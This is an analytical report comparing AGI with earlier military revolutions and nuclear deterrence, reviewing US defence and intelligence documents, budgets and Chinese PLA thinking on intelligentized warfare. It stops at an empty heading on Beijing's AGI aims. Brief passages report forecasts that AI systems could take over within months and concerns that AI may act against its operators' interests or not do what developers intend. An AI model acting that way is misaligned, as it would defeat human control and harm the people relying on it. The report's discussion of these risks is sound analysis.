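# AGI as a Military Revolution: How Defence and Intelligence Establishments See It, and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons

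## What is being claimed about AGI, nuclear weapons and military revolutions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought. Neither term has an agreed test, and US defence law uses "AGI" without defining it. The terms became more confusing in September 2026, when President Donald Trump relabelled all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) compares his usage with the phrase's original meaning.

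Officials, officers and analysts in several countries now treat advanced AI as a source of strategic advantage, and they make two comparisons. One is with a revolution in military affairs, in which armed forces change how wars are fought by combining new technology with new ways of fighting and organising. The other is with the nuclear revolution, the claim that nuclear weapons changed the purpose of military force from winning major wars to preventing them. These ideas developed separately and lead to different expectations about AI.

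### Ogarkov, Marshall and Krepinevich

The idea of a revolution in military affairs comes from the Soviet armed forces. By the early 1970s Soviet theorists had identified two periods of fundamental change in twentieth-century warfare, the first brought by mechanisation on land and in the air and the second by the arrival of nuclear weapons and missiles in the early 1950s. In the mid-1970s they announced a third, which they expected microelectronics, lasers and precision-guided weapons to bring about. Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* traces how they reached this conclusion. The Soviet army planned to attack in successive waves, and NATO was developing weapons that could hit the second wave far behind the front. Western commanders saw these weapons as a remedy for a particular problem in Central Europe, while Soviet writers thought they fundamentally changed the nature of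 war.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, backed this view. It centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors, command posts and long-range weapons that could find a target deep in enemy territory and destroy it quickly. Soviet analysts judged that such strikes were nearly as effective as tactical nuclear weapons. They also assumed that both sides would acquire the equipment at about the same rate, so the side that put the concept into practice faster and more widely would gain superiority.

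Ogarkov cared about conventional weapons partly because he no longer believed nuclear weapons could be used to fight a war. *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) collects his public statements. In 1983 he wrote that "only suicides can gamble on a nuclear first strike", and later that year that powerful non-nuclear weapons were "sharply changing the nature of war". These statements are imperfect evidence of his views, since he wrote for foreign readers as well as his own officers, and FitzGerald warns that Soviet writers often described their own doctrine under the guise of describing America's. But Soviet exercises also suggest a shift towards conventional war. Adamsky records that the possibility of a large conventional war first came up in Soviet manoeuvres in 1980 and 1981, and that the General Staff had a first vision of war with conventional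 weapons alone by 1983. So the theory that people now apply to AI began as an answer to nuclear stalemate, describing how to fight a major war without using nuclear weapons.

In Washington the most important reader of this literature was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that compares the long-run military strength of the United States and its rivals. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall wrote that his staff noticed the Soviet writings in the second half of the 1970s, when the Americans were building the new weapons and the Soviets were doing most of the thinking about them. The office first concluded that since these weapons worried Moscow, more American investment in them would worry Moscow more. The Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the theory itself, according to *The Impact of Cultural Factors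 on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*.

In 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to find out whether the Soviet theorists had been right. He wanted to know how anyone would recognise a new blitzkrieg, because armed forces had usually failed to see such changes coming. Krepinevich answered in July 1992 that a revolution was probably under way but still in its early stages. The Gulf War had given a glimpse of it, but the US military had needed nearly six months to connect its systems well enough to realise a fraction of their potential. He compared the situation to the early 1920s, when armies had tanks and aircraft but few had worked out how to use them. Marshall's office later replaced the Soviet phrase "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", mainly because some readers thought the technology itself was the revolution.

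Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, guarded against that reading in his definition. A military revolution has four elements:

- new technology
- military systems that embody it
- new operational concepts, meaning ways of using those systems in a campaign
- organisations adapted to carry the concepts out

All the elements are necessary, and together they must raise the effectiveness of armed forces dramatically, often by a factor of ten or more. Germany's advantage over France on land in 1940 lay mostly in the last two.

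Krepinevich estimated that the transition takes from about fifteen years, as with nuclear weapons and missiles, to half a century, as with the shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships. He also held that a revolution in warfare is separate from war itself and can happen in peacetime, although it took the Second World War to convince most armies of what blitzkrieg could do. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute before a war. The threshold for a revolution is also loose. The Soviet theorists counted three in the twentieth century, while Krepinevich counted as many as ten since the fourteenth. It is therefore easy to add AI to the list, and the label alone gives a defence ministry little information.

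### Brodie and Jervis

Both the Soviet list and Krepinevich's include nuclear weapons as one revolution among several. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought they were in a class of their own. He wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the chief purpose of the American military establishment had so far been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Brodie reasoned from the destructive power of a single bomb. If one bomb can wreck a city, a defence that stops most of the bombs still fails. A larger stockpile does not protect the attacker, because the victim can destroy its cities with a smaller one. An aggressor must therefore expect ruin, whatever happens on the battlefield, if its victim can still strike back. Brodie concluded that the first task of American security policy was to guarantee that ability to retaliate. He wrote this when only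 the United States had the bomb and no missile could carry one between continents, so he was forecasting from first principles.

Strategists now use the term "second-strike capability" for the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis based a fuller theory on it in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, a state generally had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could do the most damage to the enemy's society, so a strong army protected the people behind it. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, a state that loses every battle can still destroy the other. Jervis inferred that war between the superpowers should become very unlikely, crises should be rare, and small differences in the military balance should matter much less than before.

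Soviet behaviour only partly fits this. According to FitzGerald, a large part of the Soviet military maintained from 1964 to 1976 that weapons development would eventually produce a defence against nuclear attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, ended that debate with a speech at Tula in 1977, and Ogarkov afterwards wrote that a defender would always keep enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage, which is also Jervis's premise. Yet both superpowers kept buying weapons for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces to prevent retaliation. Jervis thought that in doing so they ignored their own circumstances. Later critics took the buying as a sign that second-strike forces were less secure than he supposed.

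### Three claims about AI

Much writing on AI and defence draws on both traditions at once, and in the process three distinct claims run together.

The most modest claim is that AI changes how wars are fought. Annett and Giordano (2026) make a typical case for it in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They are affiliated with the National Defense University, part of the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025), but their views are their own. They argue that AI shortens the cycle of sensing, analysis and response, and filters what commanders see, so that commanders choose among options software has already ranked. The Chinese military calls warfare shaped throughout by AI "intelligentized warfare".

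Evidence for this claim would include Krepinevich's four elements and a large gain in effectiveness. For example, a force might find and hit several times as many targets with the same number of people, or beat a similarly equipped enemy because it has reorganised around AI. Purchases and strategy papers are not enough to establish the claim. Annett and Giordano cite plans and legislation but do not measure combat results, and their first recommendation is that doctrine should specify where AI enters command decisions, so the operational element is still to come. Soviet theorists of the 1980s already expected automated data processing to shorten the time between detecting a target and destroying it, so AI may do more to complete Ogarkov's revolution than to start another. In another version of the claim, the change is slower because AI is a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity,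 spreads through the whole economy and brings benefits only after years of adaptation.

A second claim, which has two opposite versions, is that AI changes whether great powers can fight each other at all. In one, AI becomes a new absolute weapon. Each side could use it to do so much harm to the other, with no adequate defence, that war between them would make no sense. In the other, AI undoes the nuclear revolution. Better sensors and analysis would locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which retaliation depends, better defences would stop the few missiles that survived, and a major war would become winnable again, a possibility Brezhnev had rejected at Tula.

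The evidence here concerns how reliably an attacker could track every submarine at sea and what share of nuclear launchers it could destroy before they fired. An attacker that found nine submarines out of ten would still leave its own cities exposed to the tenth. Battlefield performance, which matters for the first claim, has little bearing on this one. The absolute-weapon form would require evidence of an AI capability that causes destruction on a nuclear scale and that a victim could still use after being attacked.

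The boldest claim is that the first state to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Some proponents expect a wonder weapon, a capability made possible by AGI that would overturn the military balance by itself. Others expect a broad lead in everything from cyber operations to industry. Both versions need evidence for several steps. The leader must reach AGI well before its rivals, keep them from copying it, and turn it into usable power before they catch up. It must also overcome the rivals' nuclear deterrent, because on Jervis's logic a state that can still destroy its opponent does not have to submit. The claim therefore requires that AGI will either defeat second-strike forces or offer some way around them.

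The first claim can be true while the other two are false, which was roughly Ogarkov's position on precision weapons. Confusing the claims can lead to the wrong policy. If AI only changes how wars are fought, the sensible response is to reform training, procurement and doctrine over a decade or two. If the first state to develop AGI can dictate to everyone else, a government has reason to race, and its rival may consider a preventive attack to stop it from gaining that advantage.

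### What forecasters expect

The strongest AI models of late 2026, often called frontier models, work as agents that carry out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Whether that already amounts to AGI depends on how wide "a wide range of tasks" has to be.

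Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. It defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would rather rely on, dismissing all its human researchers, than have the best human team in the world and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think this will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a level beyond AGI and close to superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In the military trade publication Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'* that superintelligent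 AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The AI Futures revision relies most on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, and they have not settled why the model missed it. Their simpler extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

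Such forecasts have erred in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct for their errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was, except the leaders of AI companies, who had expected it to be slightly faster. The AI Futures Project had also expected faster progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, completed before the November revisions, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Reactions to METR's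 estimate still vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

A short timeline only partly supports the third claim. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a large gap in capability, and military organisations would have far less than Krepinevich's fifteen years to respond. But Lifland and colleagues also think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to reproduce it. They also think companies are not on track to solve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue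 what its developers or users intend. A state has no dependable advantage if its AGI leaks or does not do what the state wants.

The evidence for these claims is of several kinds, each with its own weaknesses. Official strategies, laws and budgets show what governments want and pay for, but officials also write them to win funds and impress rivals. History shows how earlier weapons turned out, but there are few cases and only one is nuclear. Strategic theory can identify what would have to be true for AGI to defeat deterrence, but not whether it is true. Exercises show how officials reason within a scenario someone else wrote, and surveys of officers record opinion. The use of AI in current wars is the most direct test of the first claim, but much of it is secret, and the systems involved may be a poor guide to AGI. Forecasts estimate when a capability might arrive, but provide little evidence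 about what an army could do with it.

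## What US defence and intelligence documents say

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI firms and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission's report shaped later policy and launched the careers of some of the officials who carried it out. The official texts of 2025 and 2026 are similarly urgent, but they are mostly about how wars are fought, and only one of the main texts discusses AGI at any length.

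### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

The fullest statement of current military policy is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026, a memorandum from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. American officers usually distinguish the "character" of war, meaning how people fight, which changes, from its "nature", which they regard as fixed. Hegseth's claim is therefore the most modest of the three about AI, but a decade is shorter than the minimum of fifteen years that Krepinevich thought such transitions took.

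Much of the memorandum is about operational concepts and organisation, the two elements that gave Germany most of its advantage in 1940. Hegseth told each service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to develop AI tools and ways of fighting in tandem. He wanted staff to redesign procedures as if today's AI had existed when their predecessors wrote them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy may lose funding. It will take years to find out whether these orders have led the armed forces to reorganise or only to relabel what they were already doing.

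The immediate work goes into seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to give its users a first demonstration. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, described them to a House subcommittee on 14 May in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

| Project | Hegseth's aim in January | What Stanley reported in May |
|---|---|---|
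| Swarm Forge | Find new ways of fighting with and against AI, through competition | Tests of semi-autonomous swarms |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to strikes | Indo-Pacific Command is a co-leader |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulation | A simulation environment that uses data from live exercises |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Work to remove barriers between military and intelligence data |
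| Project Grant | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | The same data work, with Indo-Pacific Command as a co-leader |
| GenAI.mil | Put leading commercial models in the hands of three million staff | 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building agents for office work | No separate account |

Stanley's firmest numbers are counts of users, which are weak evidence that the tools have improved anything. His evidence of military effect came from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said in one passage that AI had cut targeting from days to seconds, and in another that it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. The two figures may describe different steps, but he did not explain how they relate. He was also addressing legislators whose support he needed for a large budget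 request.

Hegseth also changed the terms on which the department buys AI. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, which is now a "primary procurement criterion". Officials were given 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, a phrase that takes away a company's right to forbid uses the law allows. Within weeks, the department and Anthropic were in dispute over contract terms. A presidential memorandum in June extended the push for rapid adoption to the intelligence agencies.

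In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The text doesn't settle what he meant by "alignment". If he meant it in the technical sense, he was telling the armed forces to field models that may not reliably do what their operators want. He may instead have meant agreement between departments and policies, which is roughly how he used the verb later, when he ordered that existing AI guidance align with his directives. The surrounding sentences favour this second reading, since they are about learning speed and adoption rates rather than how models behave. But the memorandum is about AI, which favours the technical one.

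*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the sentence as a sign that the department will put speed first when it weighs the burden of AI security rules against dangers such as tampering. That seems right whichever kind of alignment Hegseth meant. He named testing, certification and contracting among the areas where the department must clear away "blockers", and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute.

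The department also has few people to do the checking. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The working council meant to coordinate this effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence.

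In the unclassified text, Hegseth did not mention AGI, superintelligence or nuclear weapons, and he did not name China. He wrote of an "AI arms race", but expected it to go on "for the foreseeable future", with each side constantly updating its models and tactics. A race to AGI that gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage would end when someone won, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that the Pentagon expects such an end.

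### The Annual Threat Assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and publishes an annual unclassified survey of threats. ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) came out on 18 March and gives AI far more prominence than the previous two editions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares all three editions.

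In 2024 US intelligence agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age". They were concerned about hypothetical threats, such as AI-designed chemical weapons, and about authoritarian governments that might use AI for propaganda and surveillance. In 2025 they paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, and to China's strategy for displacing the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026 they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They also wrote that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, "marking a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare".

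The 2026 edition hardly mentions disinformation or election interference, which were prominent in 2024. Defense One notes that the Trump administration has closed programmes against disinformation, while European officials still regard the threat as serious. The agencies' emphasis can therefore depend on who is in government as well as on new intelligence. The finding that AI has affected targeting is better supported, because it describes something that has already happened and the Pentagon says the same.

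Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time, summarised the assessment for the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that AI would probably make cyber threats worse and could help to design weapons. She also warned that humans must stay in control of machines that might act against American interests on their own. Hegseth's strategy two months earlier had included no similar warning.

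She said that the countries that developed quantum computers early would gain "an extraordinary technological advantage over others", partly because they could break current encryption, but she made no equivalent claim about AI. She also said that the American nuclear deterrent was secure and continued to protect the homeland, and she expected the number of missiles that threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She did not mention AI when discussing either the deterrent or the missile threat. If US analysts thought that AI was about to expose submarines or make missile defence reliable, this would have been an obvious place to raise it, though they might well keep such a judgement secret.

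### The committee on AGI

Congress has been more willing than the Pentagon to write about AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Department of Defense. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) adopted the idea that December, dropping "General" from the name, and required the Secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's AI chief.

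Congress gave the committee four main jobs:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, from frontier models to new kinds of chip
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to counter their use of it
- study what advanced AI would do to military command, including whether people could override it

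The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the bill. The committee is supposed to plan for systems that "approach" AGI, but it has no agreed way to recognise them. Congress also took no position on when AGI will arrive or whether it will be decisive.

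Congress asked for a "risk-informed" strategy with ethical and technical guardrails. Hegseth issued his memorandum three weeks after the act became law and did not mention the committee or its subject in it.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. They say this is not necessarily alarming, since the law does not require the department to announce either. They are more concerned that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once a quarter, so it may hold three or four meetings before its report is due. Its members are also among the busiest people in the Pentagon, and they may hand the work to subordinates with less authority.

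The report must reach Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee continues until the end of 2027. So little is known about its work that the report may be the first real evidence of what the Pentagon's leadership thinks about AGI.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026), he suggested that the committee examine whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other". He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development and how the United States would detect a secret Chinese data centre. These questions come closer to the idea of a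 decisive strategic advantage than anything Hegseth or Gabbard put forward, but Banks presented them as questions and wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow. In June, an amendment was filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would give the Pentagon's AI chief a standing duty to prepare for AGI.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for AI in letters, websites, reports and policy documents throughout the executive branch. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions,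 recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so the term probably covers even a simple spam filter.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, adds that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. He justified the change by saying that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found both terms side by side on State and Energy Department pages. On 4 December, Trump said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for some care.

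The Pentagon followed with an announcement on 13 November, carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In it, Stanley said that his office would use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". Under the order, "Super Intelligence" means AI of any kind, so the statement alone does not show a plan to win a race to superintelligence. Stanley also promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the new name comes with no new technical milestone and cannot change AI regulation without Congress.

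The renaming makes these documents harder to interpret. Until September, an official who wrote "superintelligence" probably meant AI beyond human ability. Now the term may refer to a logistics program, so readers have to look for a description of the capability to tell which is meant.

A less noticed change may matter more. In October Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Gabbard as Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The country's most senior intelligence official now also oversees civilian AI policy, leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, and heads the government's Super Intelligence Task Force.

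### What the money is for

Budgets are a useful check on strategy papers, because a department has to give up something else to fund a priority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) totals $1.5 trillion, and its largest AI-related sums are for drones and computing.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million the year before. According to DefenseScoop (2026), officials told reporters they wanted $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics. That equals the group's request minus the $1 billion in its regular budget, so the two figures probably cover much of the same money.

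Spending on computing is just as hard to add up. The trade outlet MeriTalk gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, of which $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing under the same initiative in fiscal 2027 alone. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* identifies a new procurement line for military-owned AI infrastructure. These figures differ in scope and duration, so adding them together would probably count some of the money twice.

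Stanley told Congress that the AI Arsenal's largest centres, of 100 megawatts or more, would train large models on classified data. Regional centres would adapt models to local needs, such as recognising particular equipment or dialects, and small mobile units would analyse drone footage near the front. Only the largest centres could plausibly contribute to AGI, and the Pentagon would still play a minor part. Stanley put private spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at more than $400 billion. The $29.5 billion request is about 7% of that, and he said that his office should use the companies' work and not try to outspend them.

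The department is also far from certain to get what it asked for. All but $1 billion of the money for the autonomous warfare group, and the whole $4.2 billion procurement line, depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending bills by simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion in total through reconciliation. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of this into the regular defence budget, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That is about a fifth of the total, and $9.4 billion of it is for the Golden Dome missile defence programme. The committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve progress in drones and other priorities. Its bill is a recommendation and leaves the final sum for AI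 open.

The funding still suggests that planning for AGI is a lower priority than buying drones, data centres and command software. The Pentagon asked for tens of billions of dollars for these technologies, all of which fit the claim that AI changes how wars are fought, while Congress gave no money to the committee it set up to consider AGI.

### Who started the race?

Hegseth describes military AI as a race, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance. Transformer argues that AI companies persuaded Washington of this idea for their own benefit. It cites Mark Zuckerberg, who warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook faced new regulation over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It also cites Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and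 whose firm won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Opponents of an AI safety bill in California said that it would help China. More recently, according to Stanciuc, the heads of several AI and chip companies signed the Super Intelligence order alongside Trump.

This is good evidence that companies exploited the idea of a race, but weaker evidence that they invented it. Transformer itself dates American fears to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

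The companies also disagree about what winning would require. Anthropic has called for strict controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called such controls misguided. Transformer replies that each administration has listened to its own set of firms and investors, which seems fair, though incomplete. The outlet also discloses that its main funder supported two of the institutions it names as influences on the Biden administration. The article criticises those institutions, so the funding does not obviously explain its argument.

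The officials' own reasons are more ordinary than those in the advertisements. Banks wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised much of the national security community in 2025, and he wanted to avoid a repeat. Stanley pointed to Chinese state investment in energy and computing, which he put at $150–300 billion over recent decades, and to Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf. Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", and his examples in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* are surveillance and targeting. A defence ministry could hold these views without being lobbied, although all three men also had programmes or policies to promote.

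The charge is stronger against a narrower idea, that China and the United States are racing to build AGI and the winner will dominate. Transformer traces this idea to a network of AI companies, think tanks and donors whose members and ideas became influential under President Biden. The idea has less influence on the present administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Hegseth describes a race to adopt AI fastest, which can be justified even if China has no secret AGI project.

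### What remains classified

Hegseth separately sent a classified annex to his memorandum, containing further special initiatives that he wanted to accelerate. The AGI committee may also attach a classified annex to its report. Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, calls for classified benchmarks of AI models, so the government may soon hold measurements of their abilities that outsiders cannot check. Unclassified information has also become scarcer. Vincent reports that the renamed AI office removed most of its leaders from its website, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, its main software for command and targeting.

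Secrecy affects the three claims about AI unequally. Officials have good reason to publicise drones and faster targeting. They have strong reasons to hide anything that affects the nuclear balance, such as how well AI can find submarines or whether it has exposed a weakness in their own forces. Public documents would look much the same whether the Pentagon had dismissed the possibility that AI could upset that balance or was spending heavily on it. The silence about AGI is slightly more informative, because Hegseth could have mentioned AGI without revealing a secret, as Congress did in a public law. This suggests that the department was not basing its open planning on AGI in January 2026, ten months before forecasters moved their dates for AGI earlier.

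## What China, Russia and US allies say and do

Chinese official writing on AI is split much as American writing is. The armed forces write about how AI will change combat, while civilian planners mention AGI mainly as a goal for science and industry. The idea that the first state to build AGI could dictate to all others is more prominent in Washington than in Beijing's published texts. But several Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI, and the Communist Party's main theory journal has begun to warn of the dangers.

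### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into stages. Mechanization gave it vehicles, ships and aircraft, "informatization" connects them through digital networks, and "intelligentization" is supposed to add AI throughout the system, from drones to headquarters. NIDS (2022), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, cites a July 2018 essay on intelligentized warfare in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, along with China's 2019 defence white paper. Both were published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the concept did not depend on large language models, let alone on AGI.

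PLA writers want to use AI in a wide range of ways, according to Defense One (2025). The simplest is to put "shallow AI" into drones and existing weapons to improve reconnaissance and precision strikes. The most ambitious is "intelligentized operational command", in which software combines data from many sources, recognises targets, predicts how the battle will develop and adjusts as results come in. One PLA general, Zeng Haiqing, also sees a use for language models in cognitive warfare, which aims to influence how an enemy thinks.

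Much of this is Ogarkov's reconnaissance-strike complex with better computing between the sensors and the weapons. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* explains that the PLA places AI within a "new revolution in military affairs". PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next development, though a distant one.

None of this requires AGI, because a program can identify a destroyer and propose a missile for it without human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. China could therefore intelligentize its forces without ever building AGI. It is also possible that a Chinese company would build AGI while the PLA was still struggling to connect its sensors. The official schedule is also slow. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), describes intelligentization as a top priority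 of President Xi Jinping and essential to the PLA's goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. A government that expected AGI to decide the military competition within a few years would probably plan differently, although the mid-century goal is older than the current AGI forecasts.

Much of what foreigners read about intelligentized warfare comes from newspapers, which rank low in the making of Chinese doctrine. According to The Strategist's *China military watch*, the party sets a theory of war, the Central Military Commission turns it into strategy, and the commission and the Academy of Military Sciences then write operational concepts and doctrine. Official military media contribute ideas at a lower level.

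American coverage can blur these differences. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an "internal Chinese military report" about future air war, but the text was an essay by the military author Chai Shan that the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, had published the previous September. The US Air Force think tank that translated it said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which is fair because *PLA Daily* is the Central Military Commission's official newspaper. But Chai's claim that air warfare will "inevitably" become intelligentized is a prediction and doesn't commit the PLA to buying or building anything. Another *PLA Daily* article, which Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarises, is even more general, urging planners to anticipate disruptive technologies and shape future wars instead of reacting to them.

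It is unclear how much of this the PLA has put into practice. NBR concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through Chinese forces, because they lack systematic access to information. PLA writers also worry about unreliable data, loss of human control and unintended escalation. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had little chance to test the theory or these worries.

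### Does Beijing want AGI?

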